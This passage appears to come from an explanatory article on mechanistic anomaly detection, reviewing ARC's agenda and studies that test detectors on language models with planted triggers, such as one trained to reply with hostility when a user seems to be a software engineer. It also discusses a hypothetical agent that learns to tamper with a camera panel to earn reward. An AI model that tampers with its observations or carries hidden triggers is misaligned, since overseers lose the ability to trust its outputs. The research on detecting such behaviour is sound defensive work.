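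Overseers also have to decide which computation to examine. Anomaly detection doesn't require an agent to forecast anything, since they can apply it to any measurable property of a network's output, such as whether it commands the panel to swing. But explaining the policy's command only shows how the image of a thief led to it. It doesn't show why the footage then contained a diamond, which depends on the panel, the lens and the room. ARC's example uses a predictor, whose computation has to account for those things in some way. For a pure policy, the overseers would probably have to examine a separate predictor as well.

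### Tests on planted behaviour

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on language models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They gave the detectors easy questions with correct answers as trusted examples, then tested them on harder questions with names that weren't in those examples.

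Each detector's score is how often it ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks. Detectors had usually done better in an earlier version of the test with only one name of each kind, apparently because they could recognise the name. So even a detector that scores well may be responding to an unfamiliar input rather than an unfamiliar reason.

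Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much stronger results. Their method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and tracks how each change affects performance on trusted examples and on a new input. If the two rise and fall together, the network probably handles them similarly. If they don't, the method flags the new input. On a language model that had learned to reply with hostility whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read the network's activity scored 0.761.

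With image classifiers, the method worked less well when the planted examples were rare. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were planted, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When 0.1% were planted, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Early results suggest that the method can also pick out unfamiliar kinds of images, which is useful for spotting errors but could produce the false alarms that worried ARC.

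These tests used classifiers and language models with planted behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that learned to tamper through reward. Keenan and colleagues say their method worked partly because a planted behaviour has to leave normal performance intact, which tends to keep it separate from the rest of what the network does. But in the vault policy, swinging the panel is part of normal performance. The method also needs examples in which people trust the network's reasons as well as its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Researchers need better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms before they can be confident that an unusual one is active.

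*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's agenda that is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations of networks at all. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

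ARC's current plan includes recording new structure in a network as it forms during training, partly because the finished weights may be too hard to decipher. This could help with the vault policy, since the link between the panel and the reward was available during training even if the finished network doesn't represent it. But the plan is at an early stage, and ARC's researcher writes that the team doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind of structure.
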